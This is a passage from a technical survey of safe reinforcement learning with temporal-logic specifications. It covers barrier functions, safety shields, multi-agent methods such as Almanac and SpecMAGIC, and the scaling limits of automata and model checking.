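Suppose a charger is 20 metres away and can move at 0.5 metres per second. The robot can move at 2 metres per second, but a disturbance can slow it by up to 0.5, and it has 30 seconds to reach the charger. In the worst case, the charger moves 15 metres further away in that time, so the robot has to cover 35 metres at 1.5 metres per second. This takes 23.3 seconds, so the robot has 6.7 seconds to spare and can continue to pursue reward. With several targets, the algorithm finds an order in which the robot can reach all of them in time, and the controller uses the smallest spare time among them.

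In the first simulation, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers at least once in every window of 90 time steps. It did so in 99.56% of cases during learning. In the second, it also had to reach two randomly moving targets within set periods and stay at each for 10 steps, and it succeeded in 95.2% of cases. Both robots earned less reward than one without such tasks.

The failures were mostly late arrivals. When the robot cannot move fast enough to meet the condition, the controller relaxes it by an amount ε, and Yüksel and colleagues prove that the delay is then at most ε/γ. But ε isn't fixed in advance, so a designer can't use this bound to calculate the latest arrival time before training. The method also assumes a robot that can move in any direction at once, known limits on the disturbance and the targets' speeds, and sensors that measure the targets' positions and speeds.

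### Knowledge and promises compared

| Method | What the designer or learner must know | What the method promises |
|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | The possible transitions that matter for safety | No violations, if the agent starts in the winning region |
| Probabilistic shield with a limit per action | The transition probabilities | A limit on the extra risk of each action, but not on the total |
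| Shield built from recorded choices | The transition probabilities | A limit on the total risk |
| Robust shield | Samples for every state-action pair, and either the possible transitions or the smallest probability | A limit on the total risk, with high confidence |
| RECREG, exact | The transition probabilities | Total risk no higher than the step limits plus the backup policy's own risk |
| RECREG, model-based | A horizon within which danger shows, and very many visits to every pair | The same limit with high confidence, after those visits |
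| RECREG, model-free | A horizon within which danger shows | The same limit, but only once learning has converged |
| Switching to the task in time | The possible outcomes of each action and which of them are likely | A minimum probability of completing the task in every episode |
| Barrier functions for moving targets | The form of the robot's motion, and limits on disturbances and target speeds | Tasks completed on time or with a delay that depends on the relaxation |

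### When a shield blocks the best policy

A classical shield preserves the best policy only if that policy never takes an avoidable risk. Without a shield, Heck and colleagues' reward-seeking agent fell into a pit in 12.5% of runs in a small corridor. The classical shield prevented every fall but permitted only 2% of the agent's actions. If occasional falls are acceptable, this shield blocks too much of what the agent learned.

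A shield that limits total risk can interfere with an agent that doesn't need shielding. In the drone task, a more careful agent crashed in 1.4% of runs, far below the 20% limit. The shield built from recorded choices still blocked about 14% of the agent's actions, because it had to allow for behaviour this agent would never have shown.

A per-step risk limit rules out policies that take all their risk in one step. Suppose a robot can reach a valuable area only by a single jump with a 4% risk, and the total limit is 5% over 100 steps. The jump is within the total limit, but RECREG blocks it because it divides that limit equally, allowing only 0.05% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest instead keeping a running risk budget, from which the agent subtracts the immediate risk of each action.

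An abstraction can also hide a distinction that the best policy depends on. A courier robot might have good reason to risk a shortcut only when its parcel is urgent. If the abstraction omits the parcel, the shield has to treat urgent and ordinary deliveries alike, and it may be unable to confirm that the robot takes the risk rarely enough. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore prove that their shield preserves near-optimal policies only if the abstract history always determines the real one. Their safety guarantee doesn't need this condition, so it still holds if a designer oversimplifies the model, though the robot may earn less reward.

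## What changes when several agents learn under temporal-logic specifications?

A learning robot can treat other robots as part of its environment. If they follow fixed policies, the transition probabilities stay fixed and the environment is an ordinary MDP. If they are learning too, the probabilities change whenever one of them changes its policy, and the first robot's estimates go out of date.

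The standard model for several agents is a Markov game. It has a set of states and, for each of n agents, a set of actions and a reward function. All agents choose their actions at once, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). Their policies form a joint policy π, and the probability of satisfying the specification φ, Pr(π ⊨ φ), depends on every agent's policy.

An agent's best response to the others is the policy with the highest value from every state when the others keep their policies fixed. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response, so no agent gains by changing its policy alone, though the agents might gain by changing together. Hammond and colleagues call an equilibrium team-optimal if no other joint policy gives any agent a higher value from any state. Many games have no team-optimal equilibrium, because what helps one agent harms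 another. Hammond and colleagues therefore give the team a common score, a weighted sum, and there is always a deterministic joint policy that maximises it.

### Two robots and one corridor

Suppose robot A stands at the left end of a corridor that is one robot wide, and robot B stands at the right end. They have to swap places without colliding:

`F a_right and F b_left and G not collision`

Each end has a bay beside the entrance. Both robots decide at the same time whether to drive in or wait in the bay until the other has come out. The satisfaction probabilities are as follows.

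| | B drives in | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A drives in | 0 (collision) | 1 |
| A waits | 1 | 0 (nobody ever moves) |

Suppose each robot runs its own Q-learning, with a reward of 1 when the formula holds. While both choose at random, driving and waiting each succeed half the time. If chance makes driving look slightly better to both, both start driving and collide in almost every run. Because they share the outcomes, they lower their estimates for driving at about the same time, and both switch to waiting. Then neither moves, the estimates for waiting fall, and the cycle can start again. Each estimate was correct for the partner's behaviour when the robot collected the data, but that behaviour has since changed.

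Separate learning can succeed if the robots happen to lean in opposite directions, because they then settle on a plan that works, but success isn't guaranteed. Hammond and colleagues cite earlier work showing that single-agent algorithms can perform poorly or fail to converge when several agents use them side by side.

A team can also settle on the wrong plan. Suppose the ground in A's bay is soft, and a robot that waits there gets stuck for good with probability 0.2. The plan in which A waits now succeeds with probability 0.8, while the plan in which B waits still succeeds with certainty. The worse plan is still an equilibrium, because neither robot can improve it alone. If A drove in, the robots would collide, and if B waited, both would be waiting.

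### One automaton per formula

In Almanac, the algorithm of Hammond and colleagues, each formula φ_j has a weight w_j, and the team looks for the joint policy that maximises

w₁ Pr(π ⊨ φ₁) + w₂ Pr(π ⊨ φ₂) + … + w_m Pr(π ⊨ φ_m).

The algorithm translates each formula into its own LDBA. A state of the product game consists of the environment's state and one state from each automaton, (s, q₁, …, q_m). As with a single agent, the algorithm does not build this product explicitly, but every agent sees the complete state.

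Each formula also has a group of agents who can make its automaton jump. When one of them does, the environment stands still for that step, whatever moves the others have chosen. (The definition leaves open what happens if two agents choose different jumps for the same automaton.)

### How the agents improve

Almanac is an actor-critic method. A critic estimates the value of the current joint policy, and each agent, as an actor, changes its own policy in the direction that raises this value. One round works like this:

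1. The agents run the current joint policy. For each formula, a critic learns a value V_j, using the discounting from the earlier section, which applies only when a reward arrives.
2. For each joint action, the agents estimate the advantage, which is how much better the action turns out than the critic's value for that state.
3. Agent i looks for a direction xⁱ in which to change its parameters θⁱ. It chooses xⁱ so that ψ · xⁱ comes as close as possible to the weighted advantages, where ψ is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability that agent i gave to its own action.
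4. Once xⁱ has converged, the agent takes a small step, θⁱ ← θⁱ + ι xⁱ, and the next round begins.

The direction xⁱ is the natural gradient, which doesn't depend on how the parameters encode the policy. An ordinary gradient does depend on this, and it can be almost zero over long stretches, which makes learning slow.

The corridor shows why small joint steps help. Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B drive in. With firm ground in both bays, the probability of success is

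a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

Its slope is 1 − 2b in the direction of a, and 1 − 2a in the direction of b. If both robots drive in with probability 0.6, both slopes are −0.2, so both learn to drive in less often. At a = b = 0.5 both slopes are zero, but this balance is unstable. If a rises to 0.51, B's slope turns negative and B drives in less often. That makes A's slope positive, and the two probabilities diverge until one robot always drives in and the other always waits. The separate Q-learners could overshoot because each acted on estimates learned under its partner's earlier policy. In Almanac's theory, which assumes that the critics learn much faster than the actors, the critics' estimates catch up with the joint policy before any actor changes it again.

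### Speed as a tie-breaker

Almanac also uses a second set of critics, with an ordinary discount factor, to favor the faster of two policies that satisfy the formulas equally well. The paper calls these critics "hasty" and the ones described above "patient".

The hasty critics must not override the patient ones. Let L_V(x) measure how far a direction x is from the patient critics' advantages, let L_U(x) do the same for the hasty critics, and let l be the smallest value of L_V that the agent has found. The agent then minimises

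L_U(x) + λ [L_V(x) − l],

while λ, which is never negative, grows for as long as L_V(x) is above l. A direction that gains speed at the expense of satisfaction becomes more and more costly, until only directions that are equally good for the formulas remain.

### Why separate policies can get stuck

Hammond and colleagues prove convergence for two versions of the algorithm. In the local version, each agent stores parameters only for its own policy, and the team converges to a local optimum (an equilibrium). In the corridor with soft ground, this may be the plan worth 0.8.

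In the global version, every agent stores the parameters of the whole joint policy. All agents start with the same parameters and share a random seed, so they draw the same joint action, and each performs its own part of it. The theorem for this version guarantees the global optimum.

Halfway between the two plans, robots that each toss their own coin collide in a quarter of runs and both wait in another quarter, so they succeed with probability 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.45. This is worse than either plan, so a team that improves step by step will not get from the inferior plan to the better one. Robots that share a coin always follow the same plan and succeed with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Every shift from the inferior plan towards the better one is then an improvement.

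Sharing takes memory and computation. With five actions each, three robots have 125 joint actions, and ten robots have almost ten million. The robots also need to see the same game state at every step, because a robot that sees a different state may draw a different joint action.

Both results hold only in the limit. If a neural network cannot represent the ideal update exactly, the theorem allows a remaining error for each formula. This error grows with the time between rewards and is larger for formulas that the best policy rarely satisfies.

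### What the weights do to safety

Suppose one formula describes the task, another is `G not collision`, and both have a weight of 0.5. A fast joint policy completes the task with probability 1.0 and avoids collisions with probability 0.8. A careful one completes the task with probability 0.7 and never collides. The fast policy scores 0.90 and the careful one 0.85, so Almanac selects the fast policy, which collides in one run out of five.

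The careful policy scores higher when the weight on safety is above 0.6. But if the fast policy collides in only 1% of runs, the weight has to be above 0.968. As with the penalties in the first section, a sufficient weight can exist, but it depends on probabilities that the designer doesn't know before training. The method that ranks speed below satisfying the specification could in principle also rank the task below safety. A team on slippery ground might then never move, since standing still in a safe place is often the safest policy.

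A weighted sum can also reward the two formulas in different runs. Compare these joint policies:

- The first delivers the goods but collides in half of its runs. In the other half it stays safe and delivers nothing.
- The second delivers safely in 40% of its runs. In the rest it collides without delivering.

The first policy scores 0.5 and the second 0.4 for any weights that add up to 1, yet the first never makes a safe delivery. Hammond and colleagues give a similar example and let the designer decide whether a weighted sum or a conjunction is more natural. For a safety rule, the conjunction `F delivered and G not collision` is usually closer to what the designer means, though it still doesn't limit the probability of a collision.

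### When a violation is permanent

Almanac's convergence proof assumes that the agents can get from any product state to any other under every joint policy. This assumption fails for formulas that express safety, such as `G not collision`, because violating them leads to a sink state that the agents cannot leave.

Taken literally, the assumption would also leave nothing to learn, because every joint policy would satisfy every formula with probability 1. On a finite product, the agents would visit every state infinitely often, including accepting states of every automaton. A later step of the proof considers groups of states that the agents never leave and that contain no reward, but such groups could not exist under the assumption.

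Restarts solve part of this problem. After each step, Almanac ends the episode with fixed probability p and begins a new one with all automata in their starting states. If a restart counts as a move, the agents can get from a collision back to the start, and from there to every reachable state, so the critics keep receiving data about all of these states.

When the critics calculate values, however, a restart must not count as a move. Otherwise the value after a collision could include rewards from the next episode, and the sink would no longer be worth 0. Almanac's updates meet this requirement because they never extend past the end of an episode, but the published proof doesn't separate the two roles of a restart. A longer proof could probably close this gap when the values are stored in a table, since the critics mainly need to visit every state often enough. It is less clear whether one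 could do so when the values are approximated.

Restarts also cause a practical problem because Almanac delays its updates until it finds a reward or a state worth 0, and a restart that comes first discards the visit. Suppose a plan succeeds after 200 steps in half of all runs and fails on the first step in the other half. With a restart probability of p = 0.01, only about 13% of the successful runs reach their reward before a restart, while every failure counts. Successes then make up about 12% of the recorded outcomes instead of 50%. The restart probability has to be small enough that the average time between restarts is long compared with the time between rewards, so this setting also depends on the unknown environment.

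The method does not protect the agents during training. The proof requires each agent to start by choosing uniformly among its actions, so the first runs in the corridor have a one-in-four chance of ending in a collision. Every joint action also keeps a positive probability throughout training, so if the two robots keep meeting in the corridor forever, every policy the team uses while learning satisfies `G not collision` with probability 0. A designer would have to make each agent always take its learned policy's most likely action, and then check the result.

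### Errors against a model checker

Hammond and colleagues tested Almanac on random Markov games with at least two states and one to five agents. For each combination of sizes, they generated ten games with random formulas and weights and trained for 5,000 episodes. They then gave each game and its learned policy to the model checker PRISM and compared the policy's weighted satisfaction probability with the best possible one. Sampling would not have been enough for this comparison, because samples cannot confirm a formula such as `G safe`.

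The table summarises the average errors. The means are unweighted averages over the game sizes that PRISM could handle.

| Agents | One formula: range | One formula: mean | Two formulas: range | Two formulas: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.07–0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.12–0.54 | 0.29 | 0.06–0.34 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.10–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.52 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02–0.44 | 0.24 | 0.12–0.25 | 0.21 |
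| 5 | 0.06–0.30 | 0.18 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.24 |

The mean error over all 75 combinations is 0.21. If the best possible score were 0.95, an average team would reach about 0.74, which is far too low for a safety rule. The errors do not grow steadily with the number of states or agents. The largest error, 0.54, comes from games with only two states and two agents, so size cannot be the main cause. Too few episodes, local optima and an unsuitable discount factor are possible explanations, but the experiment does not separate them.

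With 16 gigabytes of memory and twelve hours, PRISM failed on every game with 1,024 states. With five agents and two formulas, the largest game it could check had 32 states. The paper presents these results as preliminary. It doesn't compare against a rival algorithm or count violations during training.

### A shield for the whole team

Shields can provide the missing protection. The simplest version treats the team as one agent and applies the safety game from the previous section to joint actions. In the corridor, this central shield blocks only the joint action in which both robots enter.

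The shield has to know the state and the intended action of every agent before anyone moves. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), Ingy Elsayed-Aly and colleagues point out that the cost of computing it grows exponentially with the number of agents. They therefore divide the state space into regions and compute a separate, "factored" shield for each. In one of their examples, one shield monitors grid cells 1 to 3 and another monitors cells 4 to 6. At every step, the method works in two phases:

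1. It uses each agent's position to find the shield or shields responsible for it. Every agent has at least one.
2. Each shield checks the actions of the agents in its region and replaces unsafe ones with a default safe action, such as staying put.

Each agent now needs to communicate only with the shield for its own region, and the number of shields depends on the map, not the team size. The default action prevents collisions but doesn't help complete the task. If both robots keep choosing to enter the corridor, a shield that makes both stay will keep them in their bays forever.

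Borders between regions cause further problems. A robot in cell 3 may want to enter cell 4, which is about to become free, but the shield for cells 1 to 3 has no information about that. Xiao and colleagues report in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that factored shields reject harmless moves at borders and that agents get stuck there. In their experiments, the extra steps led to worse policies. They also note that central shielding had already failed in practice with two agents. Their dynamic shields have no fixed borders and merge when agents come close to each other, so an agent needs to share information only with its current neighbours.

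### Shields that each agent can apply alone

Some robots cannot exchange their intentions before every move. Daniel Melcer and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by splitting a central shield into one local shield per agent. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as starting from a joint action known to be safe, then adding actions to each agent's permitted list only if every combination of listed actions remains safe.

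In the corridor, each robot's list starts with only "wait". Adding "drive in" to A's list is safe because B can only wait. Adding it to B's list as well would permit both to drive in, so the method leaves it off. Each robot can now check its own action without knowing what the other is about to do, but B can no longer go first. If the method had extended B's list first, A would have to wait. The shield would still prevent every collision, but with soft ground in A's bay, it would rule out the better plan and lower the best satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.8.

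In general, the local shields permit less than the central one because they exclude every safe combination of actions that depends on coordination. Each agent must also be able to tell from its own observations which state the shield has moved to. If B cannot see whether A has left the corridor, B's list cannot depend on that. The method also still requires computing a central shield first. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists two later papers by Melcer and colleagues, one from 2024 on agents that see only part of the environment and one from 2025 on learned shields.

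*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) avoids the central shield through assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's shield relies on guarantees from other agents. In a line of robots driving through the corridor in the same direction, the first guarantees that it will never brake harder than a certain limit. The second relies on that guarantee to keep a safe distance and gives one of its own, and so on down the line. The robots can also learn in this order, so that each trains after the robots ahead of it have finished learning. The method does not allow circular guarantees, so it cannot handle two robots that approach each other and each rely on the other to wait.

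*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner choose among contracts that have already passed a safety check. In the corridor, one contract could be "A goes first" and another "B goes first". Each splits into separate lists for the two robots, so both plans remain available and the team can learn which one earns more reward. However, the robots must agree on which contract currently applies.

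### Dividing a team task by hand

A shield makes a team safe but doesn't give it a plan, which a reward machine for the team can supply. Suppose robot A has to press a button that opens a door, and robot B then has to go through. The team's machine has three states: nothing done, door open, and B through the door. A designer can divide this into one small machine per robot. A's machine gives a reward for pressing the button. B's machine changes state on the event "door open" and then gives a reward for going through. Each robot can then learn from its own position and its own machine's state, and the two robots only have to share the "door open" event.

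The division has to preserve the team's task. If B's machine omitted the open door and the task also required A to be clear of the doorway, both robots could complete their own machines while the team failed. Cyrus Neary and colleagues studied such cooperative reward machines in 2020. *SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) describes the division in that work as hand-designed and cites later methods that find one with heuristics (2023) or learn it (2025).

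Another 2020 method, by Borja León and Francesco Belardinelli, uses one machine for the conjunction of all objectives and trains the agents with independent Q-learning. Hammond and colleagues, who proposed a competing method, say it has the same convergence problems as other separate learners. In both cases, the safety of the trained team depends on the rewards, as it does for a single agent with a reward machine.

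### Teams that receive new formulas

Almanac has to train again whenever a formula changes, but warehouse robots may get a different delivery order every hour. In 2025 Yalcinkaya and colleagues proposed ACC-MARL, which makes the formula an input to the policy. It works with deterministic finite automata, which accept or reject finite runs. A neural network first learns to encode combinations of these automata as lists of numbers. Each agent's policy then receives the team's state and the numbers for every agent's task, so one policy can respond to tasks it wasn't trained on. The method is limited to one individual task per agent, and each task must end.

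SpecMAGIC also covers tasks that never end and rules about how agents work together. Its specification is a conjunction of one LTL formula per agent and any number of coordination requirements. Guo and colleagues introduce four operators for these requirements.

| Operator | Requirement | Translation into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| `α Req β` | β comes before the first α | `(not α) U β` |
| `α EachReq β` | β comes again before each new occurrence of α | A longer formula with `G` and `X` |
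| `Sync[I, α, m]` | At least m agents from the set I satisfy α at the same step | For some group of m agents, `F` (all of them satisfy α) |
| `Async[I, α, m]` | At least m agents from I satisfy α, possibly at different steps | For some group of m agents, `F α` for each of them |

In the corridor, `b_inside Req a_right` keeps B out until A has arrived, and `not Sync[{A, B}, inside, 2]` forbids both robots from being inside at the same time. LTL can express everything these operators can, but its formulas are much longer. `α Req β` allows α and β to come true at the same step, which may be too late if β is an inspection and α is entering the room. `EachReq` requires β at an earlier step.

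### A central planner and separate drivers

SpecMAGIC divides the work between a planner and the robots' policies. The planner translates each formula into its own automaton and extracts sequences of subtasks from it. A subtask has a part to reach and a part to avoid, for example "reach blue, avoid yellow". The planner then builds a joint plan by random search:

1. Pick a partial plan from those found so far.
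2. Choose some of the formulas at random and take the next subtask of each.
3. Combine everything these subtasks want to reach with everything that any of the formulas currently wants to avoid.
4. If reaching the goals would itself mean entering something to avoid, reject the step. Otherwise save the longer plan.
5. Stop when every formula's sequence is complete.

In one run with three robots, robot 0 reached yellow at step 102 and had green next on its own list. However, robot 1 had to visit magenta before robot 0 could visit green, so the planner kept robot 0 away from green. Robot 1 reached green at step 126 but had to wait for robot 2 to visit blue, which happened at step 198. Robot 1 then reached magenta at step 289, and green became available to robot 0. Robots 1 and 2 also had to be on magenta together, which happened at step 349. Robot 2 made the last visit, to yellow, at step 471.

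Each robot receives only its current subtask and laser sensor readings, not the full specification, and all robots use the same learned policy. In training, each robot gets random subtasks, with a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a cost of 1 for entering a forbidden region or hitting another robot. Either violation ends the episode, but nothing prevents violations, so this method doesn't make training safe either. During a mission, the planner needs to be told which propositions are currently true for each robot, and it replans whenever one of the automata changes state.

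Because the planner never combines the automata, it can handle larger teams. In tests with three robots, the combined automaton averaged about 99 states. With ten robots, it had more than 118,000 states after an hour and was still incomplete. The random search found a plan for ten robots in less than nine seconds.

### What the guarantee covers

Guo and colleagues prove that any plan the planner returns satisfies the complete specification. They also prove that if a suitable plan exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the search continues.

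Both theorems cover only the plan, not how the robots carry it out. The check in step 4 compares propositions without using the map, so "reach magenta, avoid yellow" passes even if yellow ground surrounds the only magenta region. Even with a feasible plan, a learned policy may drive a robot into the wrong region. Some shields limit the probability of such violations, but SpecMAGIC has no theorem that does so.

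The experiments used three robots moving among coloured regions, with five training seeds and 100 test runs per seed for each specification. Some specifications came from the distribution on which ACC-MARL had trained, while others were harder and required longer sequences.

| Method and requirements | Familiar: success | Familiar: violation | Harder: success | Harder: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
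| ACC-MARL, individual tasks | 21% | 66% | 4% | 74% |
| SpecMAGIC, individual tasks | 95% | 4% | 96% | 4% |
| SpecMAGIC, with order | 94% | 5% | 84% | 10% |
| SpecMAGIC, with counts | 95% | 5% | 94% | 6% |
| SpecMAGIC, with order and counts | 91% | 7% | 83% | 8% |

The gap between the methods is large, but both sets of results come from the paper that introduced SpecMAGIC. The paper notes that ACC-MARL assumes access to the agents' states, which the robots in this environment don't have. ACC-MARL's low scores may therefore be due more to the environment than to conditioning policies on automata. On simple tasks that only required reaching regions, ACC-MARL succeeded in 77% of runs and SpecMAGIC in 97%.

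SpecMAGIC's remaining failures probably come from how the policies drive the robots rather than from the planning. When Guo and colleagues replaced the random search with an exhaustive search of the combined automaton, the same policies had similar success and violation rates. Performance also fell with larger teams than in training, because the space was more crowded than any the policy had seen.

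Tests of endless patrols such as `G F blue and G F green and G not yellow` can count violations but can't confirm success. Within episodes of up to 2,000 steps, the teams violated 5% of individual patrols, and the rate was 16% with requirements on order and counts. If that 16% risk stayed constant over time, about 58% of those runs would contain a violation within 10,000 steps, and eventually all would.

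## What limits the size of the problems these methods can handle?

The Q-table for the slippery bridge has 6,000 entries, one for each combination of cell, automaton state and action (400 × 3 × 5). With three robots on the same grid and two formulas whose automata have five states each, the table would have 200 billion entries. Long before a table gets that large, a learner may stop receiving rewards, and a model checker may run out of memory.

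### From formula to automaton

Most formulas in published experiments have small automata. The sizes below leave out the sink for violations.

| Task | Automaton states | With n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit n places in a fixed order | n + 1 | 11 |
| Keep returning to n places for ever | n + 1 | 11 |
| Respond to an event within n steps | n + 1 | 11 |
| Visit n places in any order | 2ⁿ | 1,024 |

The last task needs so many states because the automaton has to record which of the places the robot has already visited.

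*One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) translates LTL into limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs) whose worst-case size is double exponential in the length of the formula, and no translation to LDBAs can improve on that growth in general. Fully nondeterministic automata need only a single exponential, but an agent can't use them safely because choosing the right transition may require knowing the outcomes of chance events in advance.

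An example shows where the second exponent comes from. During each shift, a courier robot reads parcel codes of n binary digits. At the end of the shift it receives a request for one code, and the formula requires that every request match a code read in the same shift. The formula compares codes digit by digit, so its length grows only with about the square of n. But the automaton needs a different state for each set of codes the robot might have read, because any code may be requested. There are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) sets, which is 256 for three digits, 65,536 for four and 4.3 billion for five. An LDBA's jump doesn't avoid this growth, because the automaton is deterministic after the jump and the shifts go on forever.

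Brozovich and colleagues describe the worst case as doubly exponential in the number of propositions. But the courier's formula uses the same few propositions no matter how long the codes are, so the relevant measure here is the formula's length.

Many learning methods use the LDBA translation from *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Sickert, Esparza and colleagues. The automaton's initial part guesses which of the formula's G-subformulas will eventually hold forever, and its accepting part checks the guess. A formula with ten such subformulas allows up to 1,024 guesses.

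Some problems need a fully deterministic automaton, such as games in which an opponent could exploit a wrong guess. The usual choice is a parity automaton, which gives every state a number and accepts or rejects a run according to which numbers recur forever. In *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*, Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017) report that these automata often grow very fast in practice. They translate the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) first, and the size of the resulting parity automaton stays within a double exponential bound. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) extends this method to formulas that refer to earlier steps, with the same bound.

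### Multiplying robots, cells and formulas

Three robots on a 20 by 20 grid have 400³, or 64 million, joint positions. Two five-state automata multiply this by 25, giving 1.6 billion product states, and each state has 5³ = 125 joint actions. At four bytes per entry, the Q-table takes up 800 gigabytes. A simulator that ran a million steps per second would need more than two days to try every entry once. A fourth robot would make the table 2,000 times larger.

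In *MoChiBA*, Sickert and Křetínský describe the size of the product as the limiting factor in checking MDPs against LTL formulas. They extended the model checker PRISM to use LDBAs, which can be much smaller than Rabin automata. A smaller automaton shrinks the product in proportion, but even with a one-state automaton, the product here would still contain the 64 million positions.

Abstraction reduces the number of positions. If a designer groups the cells into 16 blocks of 25, the three robots have only 4,096 joint positions. But the model no longer shows whether two robots in the same block are about to collide. The chance of reaching the next block also depends on where the robot is within its current block, so a single transition probability per block is an approximation. A safety method can assume the worst cell in each block, but it may then forbid two robots from ever sharing a block.

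### What a model checker can finish

In the Almanac tests from the previous section, PRISM solved none of the random games with 1,024 states, even with 16 gigabytes of memory, twelve hours and up to 100,000 rounds of value iteration. Hammond and colleagues doubled the number of states at each step, and the table shows the largest size for which they report results.

| Agents | One formula | Two formulas |
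|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 states | 512 states |
| 2 | 512 states | 256 states |
| 3 | 256 states | 128 states |
| 4 | 256 states | 32 states |
| 5 | 128 states | 32 states |

PRISM can't combine more than two formulas in this kind of problem at all.

The sizes in the table may be unusually small because the games were random. If five agents have two actions each, they have 32 joint actions. If any state can also lead to any other, a game with 1,024 states has 1,024 × 32 × 1,024, or about 34 million, transitions before the automata enlarge it. A model of a robot on a slippery grid with the same number of states, five actions and five possible outcomes per action has about 26,000 transitions.

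PRISM also had to search all joint policies for the best one. Checking a finished policy is easier, because the policy fixes what the agents do in every state. A designer may therefore be able to verify that a team satisfies its formula with probability 0.9, but not find out whether a different policy could reach 0.95.

### The price of a shield

A shield that limits the risk of each action needs a risk value for every state-action pair. That means 2,000 values for one robot on the 20 by 20 grid, and 8 billion for three robots with joint actions.

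In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present TempestPy, a Python library that computes such shields for environments with the widely used Gymnasium interface. They report no computation times or model sizes, but they state that the library stores every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states compactly.

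The library's main purpose is to save engineering work. Its predecessor, Tempest, produced a lookup table that users had to connect to their learning code themselves. With TempestPy, a designer proceeds as follows:

1. Write a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment in PRISM's modelling language.
2. State the property, for example the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps.
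3. Let the library compute, once and before training, the risk of each action if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.
4. Choose a threshold, such as 0.05. The shield then hides riskier actions from the agent or replaces them.
5. Supply a function that maps each observation to a state of the model.

For grid worlds, the accompanying MiniGridSafe environments generate the model automatically, so steps 1 and 5 are unnecessary. They add slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving characters. The tool treats these characters as opponents and computes the risk for their worst possible behaviour.

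Pranger and Könighofer trained neural-network policies in two of these environments, with five runs per setting. On a slippery cliff above lava, agents shielded with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% still fell a small number of times, while the unshielded agent kept falling throughout training. With a patrolling adversary and a threshold of zero, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and persistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively.

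The falls on the cliff are consistent with the guarantee because each threshold limits the risk of a single action, and small risks add up over a run. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones. The guarantee also holds only for the model. MiniGridSafe keeps the model consistent with the environment, but a robot's designer has to do this by hand.

### Rewards that almost never arrive

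If an untrained agent has a 10% chance of reaching each of five targets in turn, it completes the whole sequence about once in 100,000 episodes. When the reward comes only at the end, the agent learns nothing from the other episodes.

The counterfactual replay of Voloshin and colleagues, described earlier, gets more out of such failures. If a robot tries a door without the key, the learner can replay the step as if the automaton had been in the state "has the key", and the replayed step may earn a reward. The copy is valid because the door itself does not depend on the automaton's state. (If the key does change how the door behaves, the environment's state has to include it, and the copy is no longer valid.)

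*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) combines this counterfactual replay with hindsight replay, which treats the place where a run ended as if it had been the goal. A robot that missed its parking space thus learns how to reach the place where it stopped. For an automaton with |Q| states, the combination adds 2|Q| artificial experiences for each real one.

One study tested four learners on tasks for a simulated car in a car park, with 20 independent runs each. The learner without any replay method failed completely on the harder tasks. Counterfactual replay helped most when the automaton was complex, and hindsight replay helped most when the goal was hard to find. Only the learner that combined both methods learned the most difficult parking task. The experiments measured success within a time limit and provide no bound on violations.

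Replay also has limits. With the 1,024-state automaton for ten errands, each real step would produce 2,048 artificial ones. And if the robot has never stood in front of the door, it can't learn what happens there by replaying its experience with different automaton states.

### Neural networks and the proofs they leave behind

A neural network can estimate values for states the agent has never visited, so the method doesn't need a table of values. But most convergence proofs no longer apply, because an update for one state changes the estimates for others. Hasanbeig and colleagues, for example, prove no theorem for their neural-network method.

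Almanac's theorem is an exception, since it allows approximate policies. For a single formula, it guarantees a satisfaction probability within

√e × M / ((1 − γ) P)

of a local or global optimum. Here e is the average error with which the policy can represent its ideal update, M is the longest expected wait between rewards, and P is the probability that the best policy satisfies the formula.

With γ = 0.99, M = 20 and P = 1, an error of e = 0.0001 gives a bound of 20, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee a policy within five percentage points, e would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem also assumes that the critics are weighted sums of fixed features, so it doesn't cover deep-network critics.

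### One policy for many formulas

All of this effort normally produces a policy for one formula. Newer methods train a single policy on many random formulas and then give it a new one, which saves training again. They differ in what the policy receives:

- LTL2Action rewrites the formula after every step so that only the unfinished part remains. After the first food, `F (food1 and F food2)` becomes `F food2`. A neural network encodes the remainder, so nobody has to build the whole automaton in advance.
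- RAD-embeddings encodes finite automata as lists of numbers.
- DeepLTL encodes a sequence of subgoals, each with something to reach and something to avoid.
- GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for a promising sequence of subgoals.
- GenZ-LTL shows the policy only the current subgoal and treats the part to avoid as a hard constraint.

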